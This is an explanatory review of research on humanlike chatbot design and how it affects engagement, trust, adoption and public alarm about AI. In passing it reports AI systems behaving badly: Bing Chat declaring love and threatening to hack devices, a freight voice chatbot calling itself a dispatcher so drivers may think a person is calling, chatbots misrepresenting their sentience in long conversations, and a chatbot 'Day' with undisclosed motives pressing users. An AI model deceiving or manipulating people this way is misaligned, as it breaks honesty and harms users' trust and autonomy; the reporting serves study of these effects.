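# Humanlike AI design and its effects on adoption and public alarm

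## What humanlike design, adoption and risk perception mean

Humanlike AI design means giving an AI product features that resemble human traits, such as a name, a voice, a friendly tone or a habit of making small talk. Chatbot companies choose, within limits, how human their products seem. Researchers want to know whether more humanlike products spread faster and get more use, and whether they make people more worried about AI.

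For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) built chatbots ranging from machinelike to humanlike, all from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions. The most machinelike version had a robot emoji, replied at a steady speed and kept to neutral, factual answers. The most humanlike version was named Alex, or a local equivalent. It varied the speed and length of its replies, used slang and emojis, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. All the participants knew they were talking to a machine.

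People rated the second version more humanlike, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not shift significantly. These ratings measure impressions. Determining whether Alex would win more users, or leave people more afraid of AI, requires other measurements.

### Cues, impressions and descriptions

A humanlike cue is a feature of the product, such as the name Alex or variable reply speed. Perceived humanlikeness is how human the system seems to a person who uses or watches it. Anthropomorphism is the mental step between the two, in which people attribute feelings, intentions or other human traits to something that isn't human.

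Researchers often use "humanlikeness" and "anthropomorphism" interchangeably, and Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that this muddles the evidence. Writing about robots, they point out that a humanlike cue and the expected impression can each occur without the other. A designer may add a face that people don't respond to, and people may read intentions into a plain machine that was never meant to look human. Even when people do attribute a mind to a robot, they can disagree about what it thinks or feels. If a robot backs away from someone, one onlooker may think it is frightened and another may think it is polite.

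Their definition of humanlike design requires an intention to mimic people, which doesn't quite fit chatbots. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted ChatGPT's output into 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour, including apologies, cheerfulness and talk of its own thinking. They note that such behaviour can come from deliberate design or emerge from the training data. Both can reasonably count as cues, since the user sees the same words either way.

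Humanlike language about AI is distinct from humanlike design, because a journalist can write that a model "thinks" without anyone altering the model. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of wording on 815 people in the United States. They edited the same articles into two versions, one describing how models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other referring to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on loss of human control, the replacement of workers or AI's overall effect on society. Views did change in a separate group that read articles about the dangers of AI, so the survey could detect a change.

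A more direct message can change what people think AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, while another group saw no video. Those who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the other groups did, and the result held in a second study. This doesn't conflict with the experiment by Hou and colleagues, who changed only the phrasing of a message and asked mostly about consequences, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the message itself and asked about mental capacities. Comparisons of real products need care because, if one company advertises a companion and another a tool, a difference in how people react may come from the advertising.

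### Why people respond socially to machines

People treated computers socially long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people unthinkingly applied social rules, such as gender stereotypes, politeness and reciprocity, to computers. Researchers call this line of work "Computers Are Social Actors".

The best-known experiment dates from 1994. A computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, 5.6 compared with 4.5 on the study's index, much as a person might judge someone more kindly to their face. The computer had no name or voice and never called itself "I".

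Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation for such results. Participants typically denied that a computer deserved social treatment, yet they behaved as if it did. If Nass and Moon are right, a humanlike cue could change how people use a chatbot without changing what they believe about it, and so perhaps without making them more alarmed.

A later experiment did not reproduce the politeness result, though. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original with 132 people instead of ten in each group, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, which would matter a good deal for chatbots. But participants today may assume that all computers share data, so they may have been polite in both rooms. The original study was also so small that it may have overstated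 the effect. A desktop tutor is also not much like Alex. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved one encounter with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to their users.

A theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007 deals with the conscious side, and with why the same machine seems human to one person and not to another. It has three factors, which *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* explains in relation to AI:

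- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and human appearance, behaviour or speech brings that knowledge to mind. Alex's name and small talk work this way.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to predict and control what is around them. When a system is hard to understand, "it wants to" or "it thinks that" offers a ready explanation.
- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack human connection are readier to find social qualities in a machine.

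A designer can choose Alex's name but can't control how lonely the user is, so the theory predicts that the same cues will give different users different impressions. A study that reports only an average will miss these differences.

### Minds that plan and minds that feel

"More humanlike" can also mean more than one thing. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. Two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control, memory and thought) and experience (hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness), accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

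The two dimensions predicted different moral judgments. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). The more experience they saw, the more painful they would find it to harm the character (0.85). Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that the scheme may describe how people tell beings apart, not how they divide up mental life itself. This objection matters less for comparing chatbots with people, which mainly requires telling beings apart.

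Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacities from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged about 59 for capacities related to intelligence, which is close to what Gray and colleagues call agency, and about 12 for experience. People who gave higher intelligence ratings were more likely to follow advice they believed came from ChatGPT, while those who gave higher experience ratings were slightly less likely to.

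Those are correlations, but experimental evidence supports a similar split. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, researchers varied how much agency and experience a bot seemed to have, then had people play games with it for points or money. Perceived agency affected how much people trusted the bot, and perceived experience affected how generous they were to it. Perceived experience may also be more unsettling than perceived agency. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* argues that people expect machines to plan and calculate, whereas a machine that seems to feel conflicts with their idea of what a machine is.

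### What counts as adoption, and what counts as risk

Adoption starts with first trial, when someone uses a product for the first time. Engagement is how much people use it once they have started, for example in messages per session. Continued use is whether they come back. Adoption speed, meaning how quickly the share of people who use a product grows, depends on trial and continued use:

users next month = users this month × share who return + new users

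If a chatbot has 100 users, 80 of them return the next month and 30 new people join, it then has 110 users, even if each of them sends twice as many messages. Engagement may well lead to continued use, but that needs its own evidence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured how much people wrote and whether they said they would use the chatbot again. Their participants had already agreed to talk to it, so the experiment can't show whether Alex would attract more people.

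Perceived risk also has two kinds. Perceived personal risk is the harm people expect from their own use of AI, such as a privacy breach or bad advice. Perceived societal risk is the harm they expect AI to do to society, from job losses to a loss of human control. The same person can feel safe asking a chatbot for a recipe and still expect AI to badly damage the job market. Hou and colleagues asked about societal risk when they asked people whether they agreed that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Public alarm is a high level of perceived societal risk across a population, as measured by polls.

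Perceived risk can also fall as actual risk rises. Karami and colleagues warn that an emotional connection with a chatbot can lead people to disclose sensitive information without realising what that means for their privacy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list 21 concerns about treating AI as human, with a separate group for risks to society and institutions. Their list describes what scholars think could go wrong and doesn't measure how worried the public is.

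### From cue to use, and from cue to alarm

The two effects start from the same cue and can then part company:

```
                              +--> easier, more pleasant or
                              |    safer-seeming to use
                              |      --> trial, engagement,
humanlike --> perceived ------+          continued use
cue           humanlikeness   |
                              +--> seems to rival or
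                                   resemble people
                                     --> perceived societal risk
                                     --> public alarm
```

The lower path has two likely routes. Realistic threat is the feeling that a machine endangers jobs, resources or safety, and identity threat is the feeling that it blurs what makes humans distinct. Apparent agency plausibly increases realistic threat, and apparent experience identity threat, though this is a hypothesis to test. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argues that humanlike AI could be useful by raising alarm.

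The diagram is a simplification. If Nass and Moon are right, some cues affect use without first changing what people believe about the machine. The paths may also affect each other, because using a chatbot could calm people or worry them, and worry could put them off using it.

Researchers would show the upper path by randomly offering people versions of a product that differ only in their cues, then recording who tries it and who is still using it weeks later. They would show the lower path by randomising in the same way and then asking about jobs, human control and society. They should include people who only watch or hear about the product, since much of the public meets AI that way. In both cases they should check that the cues made the system seem more human, because otherwise a null result could mean only that people didn't notice cues such as emojis.

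A survey that finds a link between AI use and worry can't show on its own that using AI reassures people. Suppose 60 of 100 calm people use AI, but only 20 of 100 worried people do, because their worry keeps them away. A quarter of users are then worried, compared with two thirds of non-users, even though using AI hasn't changed anyone's mind. Age, occupation or news habits could produce the same pattern by affecting both use and worry. Such a survey also contains no information about cues, so it can't distinguish humanlike products from machinelike ones.

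### Measuring an effect, and measuring its absence

Studies in this field often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report a d of 0.25 for the number of messages people sent to the most humanlike version compared with the most machinelike one. If people sent the machinelike version 8 messages on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a d of 0.25 would mean an average of 9 messages to the humanlike version. If the data were also bell-shaped, a random user of the humanlike version would send more messages than a random user of the machinelike one about 57% of the time. That difference would be hard to spot in any one person, but it might matter to a company with millions of users.

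The same researchers tested trust with a game in which people decided how many points to give the chatbot. The difference was almost zero (d = 0.002). A tiny or non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small or too noisy, so they also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across the comparisons between versions, the Bayes factors ranged from 11.9 to 34.6 in favour of "no effect". At 11.9, someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should end up about 92% confident that there was none. This applies to the average effect, which can be zero even if trust rises in some groups and falls in others.

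The result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. Colombatto and colleagues had decided to treat a Bayes factor as conclusive only below 0.3 or above 3. They first tested whether seeing consciousness in ChatGPT was associated with taking its advice either more or less often, and got an inconclusive 0.47. When they tested only for taking advice more often, they got 0.02, meaning the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was a positive one.

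## Which features make an AI system seem human

Before building the different versions of Alex, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied what people notice when they judge how human a chatbot is. Between August and October 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for four to five minutes in their own language, on everyday topics such as food. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its instructions prohibited it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions.

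About 68% of participants rated the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, while 25% chose the machinelike end of the scale. In two open-ended questions, participants also described what, if anything, had made them feel they were talking to a human and what had made them feel they weren't. Their answers were mostly about the conversation, including its flow (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%), its response speed (22.5%) and its authenticity (18.4%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

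These percentages count every mention of a topic, whether it made the person think the chatbot was human or a machine. Response speed includes both people who found the quick replies natural and people who thought no human could type that fast. The figures show what people consider when they judge a chatbot, but they don't show which features make it seem human.

The sorting of the answers was also rough. The researchers drew up 38 categories, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro applied them to all the answers. When two researchers independently sorted a test set of 100 participants' answers, their average agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rare categories pulled that average down, but better sorting could still change the order of the top few topics. Only a far larger error would make consciousness nearly as common a topic as conversation flow.

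### Ratings and reasons

On the rating scales, the same people readily called the chatbot conscious:

| Trait | Participants who rated the chatbot as having it | Participants who mentioned it in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that a rating item can prompt the idea it is meant to measure. Someone who has just discussed recipes with a chatbot may never have wondered whether it was conscious before reading the questionnaire. Ratings were high on all ten items, including one about having a soul, and no more than 30% of participants chose the less humanlike end of any item. It seems unlikely that so many people had formed settled views about a chatbot's soul after four minutes.

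Still, the two question formats measure different things. The open questions were about what had made people feel they were talking to a human, and people can't observe consciousness directly in a chat. Someone who believed the chatbot was conscious might still answer that it replied quickly and understood a joke, because that was the evidence they had. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the 75% were insincere, but a high consciousness rating can't explain why a chatbot seems human, and it is weak evidence of a firm belief. Unlike the 75%, the US adults surveyed by Colombatto and colleagues rated ChatGPT very low on experience. The samples and questions differ, but results this far apart suggest that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

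Intelligence raises another problem, because people can call a chess program intelligent without finding it at all human. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, offer a typology that keeps such judgements apart. It divides the perceived humanlikeness of text chatbots into appearance, capacity and personality. For each, the researchers distinguish direct measures, which ask about humanlikeness outright, from indirect ones, which ask about traits that people associate with humans. They tested the measures on 373 people, using cues common in customer service chatbots. A factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together, supported nine indirect measures:

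| Dimension | Indirect measures |
|---|---|
| Appearance | overall impression; specific humanlike features |
| Capacity | feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
| Personality | competence; warmth; morality |

Feeling and desiring closely resembles what Gray and colleagues call experience, and choosing and thinking resembles agency. Communicating is a separate capacity here, which suits chatbots. Most of the open answers in the ten-country study would fit under communicating, whereas consciousness is closer to feeling. A single "humanlike" score mixes communicating with feeling. Ischen and colleagues recommend using direct and indirect measures together. The chess program shows why, because a high competence score alone is weak evidence of whether people see a machine as human.

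### Who sees more humanness

In the ten-country study, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for humanlikeness on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This difference of 0.69 points (Cohen's d of about 0.57) is well above the 0.39 points that separated Alex from the most machinelike version.

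The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers grouped the countries after seeing the results, which makes the gap look wide, and most countries had only 100 participants. GPT-4o may also write more naturally in some languages than in others. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) partly addresses the language problem. In that study, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria rated chatbots in transcripts drawn from a shared set of 2,240 simulated conversations. Nigerians still rated the chatbots more humanlike than Americans did. Differences in the chatbot's fluency can't explain that result, but a habit of choosing higher numbers on rating scales could.

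In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a system more or less humanlike than the one they had just used, and 76.2% chose "more" or "much more". This preference was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States. Participants in those countries also tended to see the system as more humanlike, but with only ten countries the correlation (0.52) wasn't statistically significant. The question did not specify what "more humanlike" meant. Given what participants had noticed, many may have wanted a smoother conversation rather than a chatbot that talks about its feelings.

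Humanlikeness ratings rose with age until about 48 and then fell. They didn't differ significantly between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI. In a separate US sample of 628 people, Anthis and colleagues found that frequent users gave higher humanlikeness ratings than others. Neither finding on usage supports Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses to computers fade with familiarity, though people who find chatbots humanlike may simply use them more.

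### Humanlike wording

"Conversation flow" and "authenticity" are hard for a designer to act on. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines individual sentences instead. The researchers collected 395 outputs from 50 sources, such as news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a system as humanlike or an exchange with it as harmful. From these and earlier research, they derived 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human. These include obvious types, such as expressions of emotion, relationships and embodiment, and some that had received little attention, such as expressions of vulnerability and of a right to privacy.

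They also give five broader things to look for: whether the text suggests inner states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy or skill at communicating. One sentence can do several of these at once. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to cook and gets this reply:

> Hmm, good question! I'd go for the lentils. I remember you saying you can't stand beans, and I'd hate to spoil your evening.

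"Hmm" imitates a pause in speech, and "good question" is agreeable. "I'd go for" expresses a preference, "I remember" claims a memory, and "I'd hate to" claims an emotion and some concern for the user. Most of that disappears in a rewrite:

> Lentils would work. Your earlier message ruled out beans.

The second version gives the same advice. It still makes a recommendation and draws on an earlier message, and to some readers it may sound like a curt person. DeVrio and colleagues argue that all language is fundamentally human, so rewriting cannot make text entirely free of human qualities. They also warn against treating emotional language as more human than plain language, since that implies that people who speak plainly are less human.

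Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not make it seem less human. A sentence such as "I'm just a language model!" may suggest that the system can reflect on its own limits. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, US participants found simulated chatbots less likable and less reliable when the chatbots mentioned that they were AI, but the researchers don't report a drop in perceived humanlikeness.

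The taxonomy is deliberately broad. It includes any expression that somebody might read as humanlike, with no measure of how strongly each one affects people. Its cases are also unusually striking, because someone had thought each one worth publishing. Fifteen of the 50 sources concern Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose outputs included declarations of love and threats to hack people's devices.

The ChatGPT replies that Karami and colleagues sorted are milder. Typical examples are "I apologize for the confusion" and "Glad you enjoyed it!" The researchers often got disclaimers when they asked models directly about their inner states, so they also used role play and indirect questions to draw out humanlike replies. How human a chatbot sounds therefore depends partly on what the user says to it, and a test with one question and one answer will miss much of that variation.

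### Behaviour over several turns

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four systems from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They had another copy of Gemini play a human user and hold 960 five-turn conversations with each system, where a turn is one user message and one reply. The topics ranged from making friends to planning a trip. The study measured 14 behaviours. A program counted first-person pronouns, and three models judged whether each reply showed any of the others, such as empathy, claims of emotion or references to a personal history. A judged behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three models found it.

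The four systems behaved similarly. Building a relationship with the user was the most common kind of behaviour. Only validating the user and using first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of each system's replies. The systems showed the most humanlike behaviour in friendship and life coaching conversations.

For nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed them. These behaviours don't necessarily need a long conversation to emerge, because that range includes the second reply. If first appearances were spread evenly over five turns, 80% of them would fall in turns two to five. Humanlike behaviour was also more likely in a reply if the previous reply contained some, and this pattern was strongest for two rarer kinds, claims about inner states and claims about having a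 body. The topic of the conversation may account for part of this, as a user who asks about feelings once may well ask again.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether such behaviour affects real users by having 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first was instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. On average, users rated the first version's humanlikeness 4 out of 5 and the second's 3.25. A random user of the first version would give a higher rating than a random user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Users of the first version also used more human terms when describing the chatbot in their own words. Because the two versions differed on many behaviours, the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

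*CompanionSim* tested the behaviours separately and found an effect in the opposite direction. Anthis and colleagues simulated conversations of four to eight messages, instructing the chatbot to show one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user, claiming emotions or describing its past. In the four-country study, readers rated these chatbots slightly less humanlike than chatbots without such instructions (a coefficient of −0.06). The smaller US study found a similar drop that wasn't statistically significant. Chatbots that claimed a romantic relationship with the user tended to get the lowest ratings. One answered a question with "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking". Claims to have a sister or a friend also lowered the ratings in the larger study.

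Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a chatbot rich in humanlike behaviour with one stripped of it, whereas the comparison chatbots in *CompanionSim* were already fairly warm, and an automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations whose instructions hadn't called for it. Perhaps ordinary warmth makes a chatbot seem more human but sudden intimacy makes it seem fake. Also, people in the first experiment were users, while people in the second read someone else's conversation. If the role matters, a chatbot could seem human to its users but artificial to people who see only screenshots, and studies of users would be a poor guide to how the wider public sees it.

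All these conversations are short compared with some real ones, and five turns can't show how a chatbot behaves, or how human it seems, after much longer contact. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from people who had long, frequent chatbot conversations, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, though this is a correlation.

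### Six kinds of feature

*Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) uses an older scheme that divides humanlike cues into visual, verbal, auditory and invisible ones. Sorting features by what a company would have to change is more useful for comparing products. For example, a joke and a remembered birthday are both verbal cues, but the second also requires the product to store information.

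| Kind of feature | Examples | Evidence on perceived humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | name, picture, voice | Experiments change it along with other features |
| Language | "I", slang, fillers, opinions | Detailed taxonomies, few tests of single expressions |
| Timing | reply speed, pauses | Users often mention it, but its separate effect is unclear |
| Social behaviour | empathy, small talk, claims of friendship | Higher ratings among users, slightly lower among readers |
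| Memory | recalling a preference or an earlier chat | Mostly examples of chatbots claiming to remember |
| Independent action | starting a task, changing a plan, contacting someone unprompted | Mostly from chatbots that steer a conversation |

These kinds of features overlap and affect one another. In an experiment based on a hypothetical scenario, Chen, Li and Ham varied a chatbot's appearance and conversational style separately. People were more willing to disclose information when the two matched. A human face seems to make people expect humanlike language, so mechanical language disappoints them. The result suggests that the same name or picture could help one product and harm another, although the experiment measured willingness to disclose information, not how human the chatbot seemed.

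The features are hard to rank mainly because they were tested in bundles. In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a package of name, emoji, informal tone and variable speed raised humanlikeness ratings by 0.20 points, and a package of warmth and friendly questions raised them by 0.18. Neither package had a clearly larger effect, and the effect of speed alone remains unknown. The researchers assumed that steady, fast replies seem mechanical and uneven ones seem human, which is plausible, but some users may mistake a delay for a fault. All these experiments used text, so they didn't test voice, where pauses and interruptions could matter much more.

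A chatbot's claim to remember is separate from its ability to do so. One output in the collection by DeVrio and colleagues includes the words "I will remember this conversation", which a chatbot can produce whether or not it stores anything. A product can also use stored information without mentioning it, as the plain version of the lentil reply does. Some of the people who praised the chatbot's understanding of their perspective may have been responding to its use of their earlier messages. But they talked to it only once, so their answers can't show how people react when a system brings up something from last month.

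The evidence is thinnest on independent action. Karami and colleagues have a category for autonomy and agency, with examples such as "I made several changes to", but it covers how a chatbot words its replies, regardless of what it has done. The closest study of behaviour is *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), in which 22 people talked for a month with a chatbot named Day. Day had conversational motives that participants didn't know about at first. Sometimes it kept pressing for more detail about their feelings, which made it seem more intentional and left some people feeling pushed. When it said things like "I'm getting bored, let's switch topics", people felt that it was deliberately taking over, and one participant said, "It has a mind of its own."

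Day took the initiative only within a chat, and it announced its motives in very human language. An AI agent that books travel or edits code on its own could instead work for hours outside a chat and then report the result in one dry sentence. People might see little humanlikeness in it because it offers little conversation to judge, or they might see a good deal of agency in it because it plans and makes choices. The experiments above can't settle this because their participants only talked to chatbots or read transcripts. A direct test would keep an agent's wording the same and vary only whether it waits for instructions, asks before acting or starts by itself. It would also need to measure agency and experience separately.

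## Experiments on whether humanlike design increases use

A company may make its chatbot more humanlike in the hope of getting more people to try it, increasing how much they use it, or keeping them coming back. Experiments usually test only one of these effects, and rarely the first. In many, researchers ask participants whether they would use the chatbot again but don't check whether they do.

### More conversation, but no more trust

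In the experiment with Alex, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied presentation (the name, emoji, tone and rhythm of the replies) and sociability (warmth and friendly questions) independently, and tested all four combinations with about 600 people each. The separate effects on perceived humanlikeness, 0.204 and 0.181 points, add up to 0.385, almost exactly the 0.386 points for the full package. On average, then, the effects of presentation and sociability were largely independent of each other.

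People also wrote more to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25), though the paper describes this measure as the number of messages in the text and as their average length in a figure caption. Either way, the increase may not mean that people enjoyed the conversation more. The sociable chatbot asked questions, which invite replies. It also wrote more without being instructed to, and the researchers think that each side's extra writing may have encouraged the other's.

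To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points that could be exchanged for money. Participants decided how many points to send to the chatbot, the researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot decided how many to send back. Someone who sent 40 points would keep 60, and the chatbot would receive 120. The participant would then finish with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, or 60 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points.

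Participants sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot (d = 0.002), and they didn't report significantly more trust in the most humanlike one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that participants didn't see it as more competent or closer to their own goals, and suggest that people need to see those qualities in a chatbot before they trust it more.

The game is a narrow test of trust, though, because a pleasant chat about food gives people little reason to expect generosity from an opponent competing for their points. Such a chat might still affect whether they follow the chatbot's advice about a recipe or a medical symptom. The conversations covered only everyday topics, so the experiment can't show how humanlike design affects trust when more is at stake.

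### Opposite results in Brazil and Japan

Results in some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike design led people to write more, be more willing to use the chatbot again, see it more as a friend and report more trust in it. In Japan, people who used the version with a humanlike presentation and factual conversation were less willing to use it again, saw it less as a friend and reported less trust in it.

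Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and therefore quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. However, the drop came in a version that had a human name and a casual tone but little warmth. People may have disliked the mismatch, which would fit Chen, Li and Ham's finding that people disclosed more to a chatbot whose appearance matched its conversational style.

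Participants in Japan, India and Egypt did not find even the most humanlike version significantly more human than the machinelike one. If the design barely changed how human the chatbot seemed in Japan, its slang, uneven reply speed or some other feature may have put people off there.

The country results are also fragile. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.40 but not the 0.25 found in the full sample. The researchers compared three versions with the machinelike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of those would look significant even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem, and they describe the country results as exploratory. The contrast between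 Brazil and Japan is a good reason to run a larger study in both countries before a company ships different chatbots to each.

### Keeping truck drivers on the line

A field experiment in China comes closer to measuring first trial, because participants could hang up on the chatbot. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), Xu, Dai and Yan worked with YunYou Freight, a platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice chatbot phoned drivers, described a load and asked whether they could take it. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call.

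Some versions used interjections, such as "well" and "super", and some used fillers, such as "so, um". Some began by telling the driver that the caller was an AI. The table shows the difference between each version and a plain call with none of these features, in percentage points:

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
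| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Xu and colleagues estimate that roughly 85% of drivers responded to the plain call and 35% showed interest, so the changes from adding a few syllables are large. More humanlike speech wasn't always better, though. Adding interjections to fillers didn't raise the response rate, and significantly fewer drivers showed interest than with fillers alone.

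Disclosure reduced responses by 11.1 points without reducing interest in the load. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up on an AI that identified itself would have turned down the load anyway, so the drop may matter less than it seems to.

*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, a summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Xu works, describes the benefit of humanlike speech as similar with or without disclosure. That is true of interest in the load, which rose by 13.3 points without disclosure and 15.0 with it, but not of the response rate. Among calls with both kinds of humanlike speech, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points.

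A more basic problem is that, in the versions without disclosure, the chatbot introduced itself as the platform's dispatcher, and many drivers may have believed a person was calling. Its hesitations could then have worked by making the deception more convincing. Everyone who talked to Alex knew it was a machine, so the two experiments don't necessarily measure the same thing.

The calls that disclosed the caller was an AI are a better test of whether people respond to a humanlike machine. Among these calls, the humanlike version increased the response rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with the plain version. This suggests humanlike speech can keep people on the line even after they hear that the caller is an AI. The result isn't quite conclusive, because the chatbot called itself the dispatcher a moment later, which may have left some drivers unsure whether they were talking to a machine.

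*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* attributes the improvement to trust, since drivers gave more information to the humanlike versions. Humanlike design made no difference in the trust game, but participants there were risking points on what they knew was a machine. The drivers may have mistaken the chatbot for a colleague and only been answering its question about where their truck was.

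These results don't directly measure adoption. The drivers had already registered with the platform, so answering the phone is only a rough stand-in for trying a new product. Drivers who showed interest also hadn't agreed to anything yet, because the chatbot left the price for someone else to discuss later.

### Names, faces and raised expectations

In *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, Tsai and Chuan (2024) tested a chatbot's identity and conversational style separately, using a chatbot for the energy drink Red Bull in Taiwan. One identity had a human name, Xiao-Luo, and a human face. The other was presented as Red Bull's chatbot, with a picture of the product. Each had a sociable version, with jokes, emojis and questions about the user's day, and a plainer one. The main experiment had 168 participants, about 42 per version.

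The human name and face made the chatbot seem less warm and less enjoyable to use. On seven-point scales, users rated Xiao-Luo 3.83 for warmth and 3.00 for enjoyment, compared with 5.33 and 5.53 for the product chatbot. Sociable conversation had a smaller, positive effect, raising warmth from 4.30 to 4.86 and enjoyment from 4.07 to 4.47.

People liked the version with the human name and face less, even though a separate test had confirmed that it looked more humanlike, with a rating of 3.94 compared with 2.06.

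The results for each combination of identity and conversation style are more informative than the averages. Xiao-Luo, the chatbot with a human identity, was rated only 3.09 for warmth with the plainer conversation and 4.46 with the sociable one. Its plainer version did worst here, and it resembles the combination that did badly in Japan. The product chatbot with sociable conversation scored highest for enjoyment, at 5.97. Tsai and Chuan think people found it funny for an obvious machine to be so chatty. A simpler explanation is that a can of Red Bull suits a Red Bull chatbot better than a stranger does.

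The experiment took place in late 2019 with a scripted chatbot that could do little more than recognise whether users agreed or disagreed with its suggestions. A human face may have led people to expect more. Current language models come much closer to meeting such expectations, so a name and face may do less damage now. Tsai and Chuan also measured only ratings and intentions, such as whether people would recommend the website, and not whether anyone used the chatbot for longer or returned to it.

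Disappointed expectations may matter most when people are already upset. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022) combined data from a telecommunications company with four experiments on customer service chatbots. When customers were angry at the start, a more humanlike chatbot lowered their satisfaction, their opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The researchers' explanation is that people expect a humanlike chatbot to be more capable, and angry customers punish it when it isn't.

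The same design can therefore succeed in one part of a business and fail in another, depending on how angry the customers are. People are seldom furious when they use a chatbot that recommends videos, but they often are when they use one that handles billing complaints. An experiment with paid participants in a neutral mood, such as the one with Alex, would miss the effect of anger almost entirely.

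### Voice and time spent

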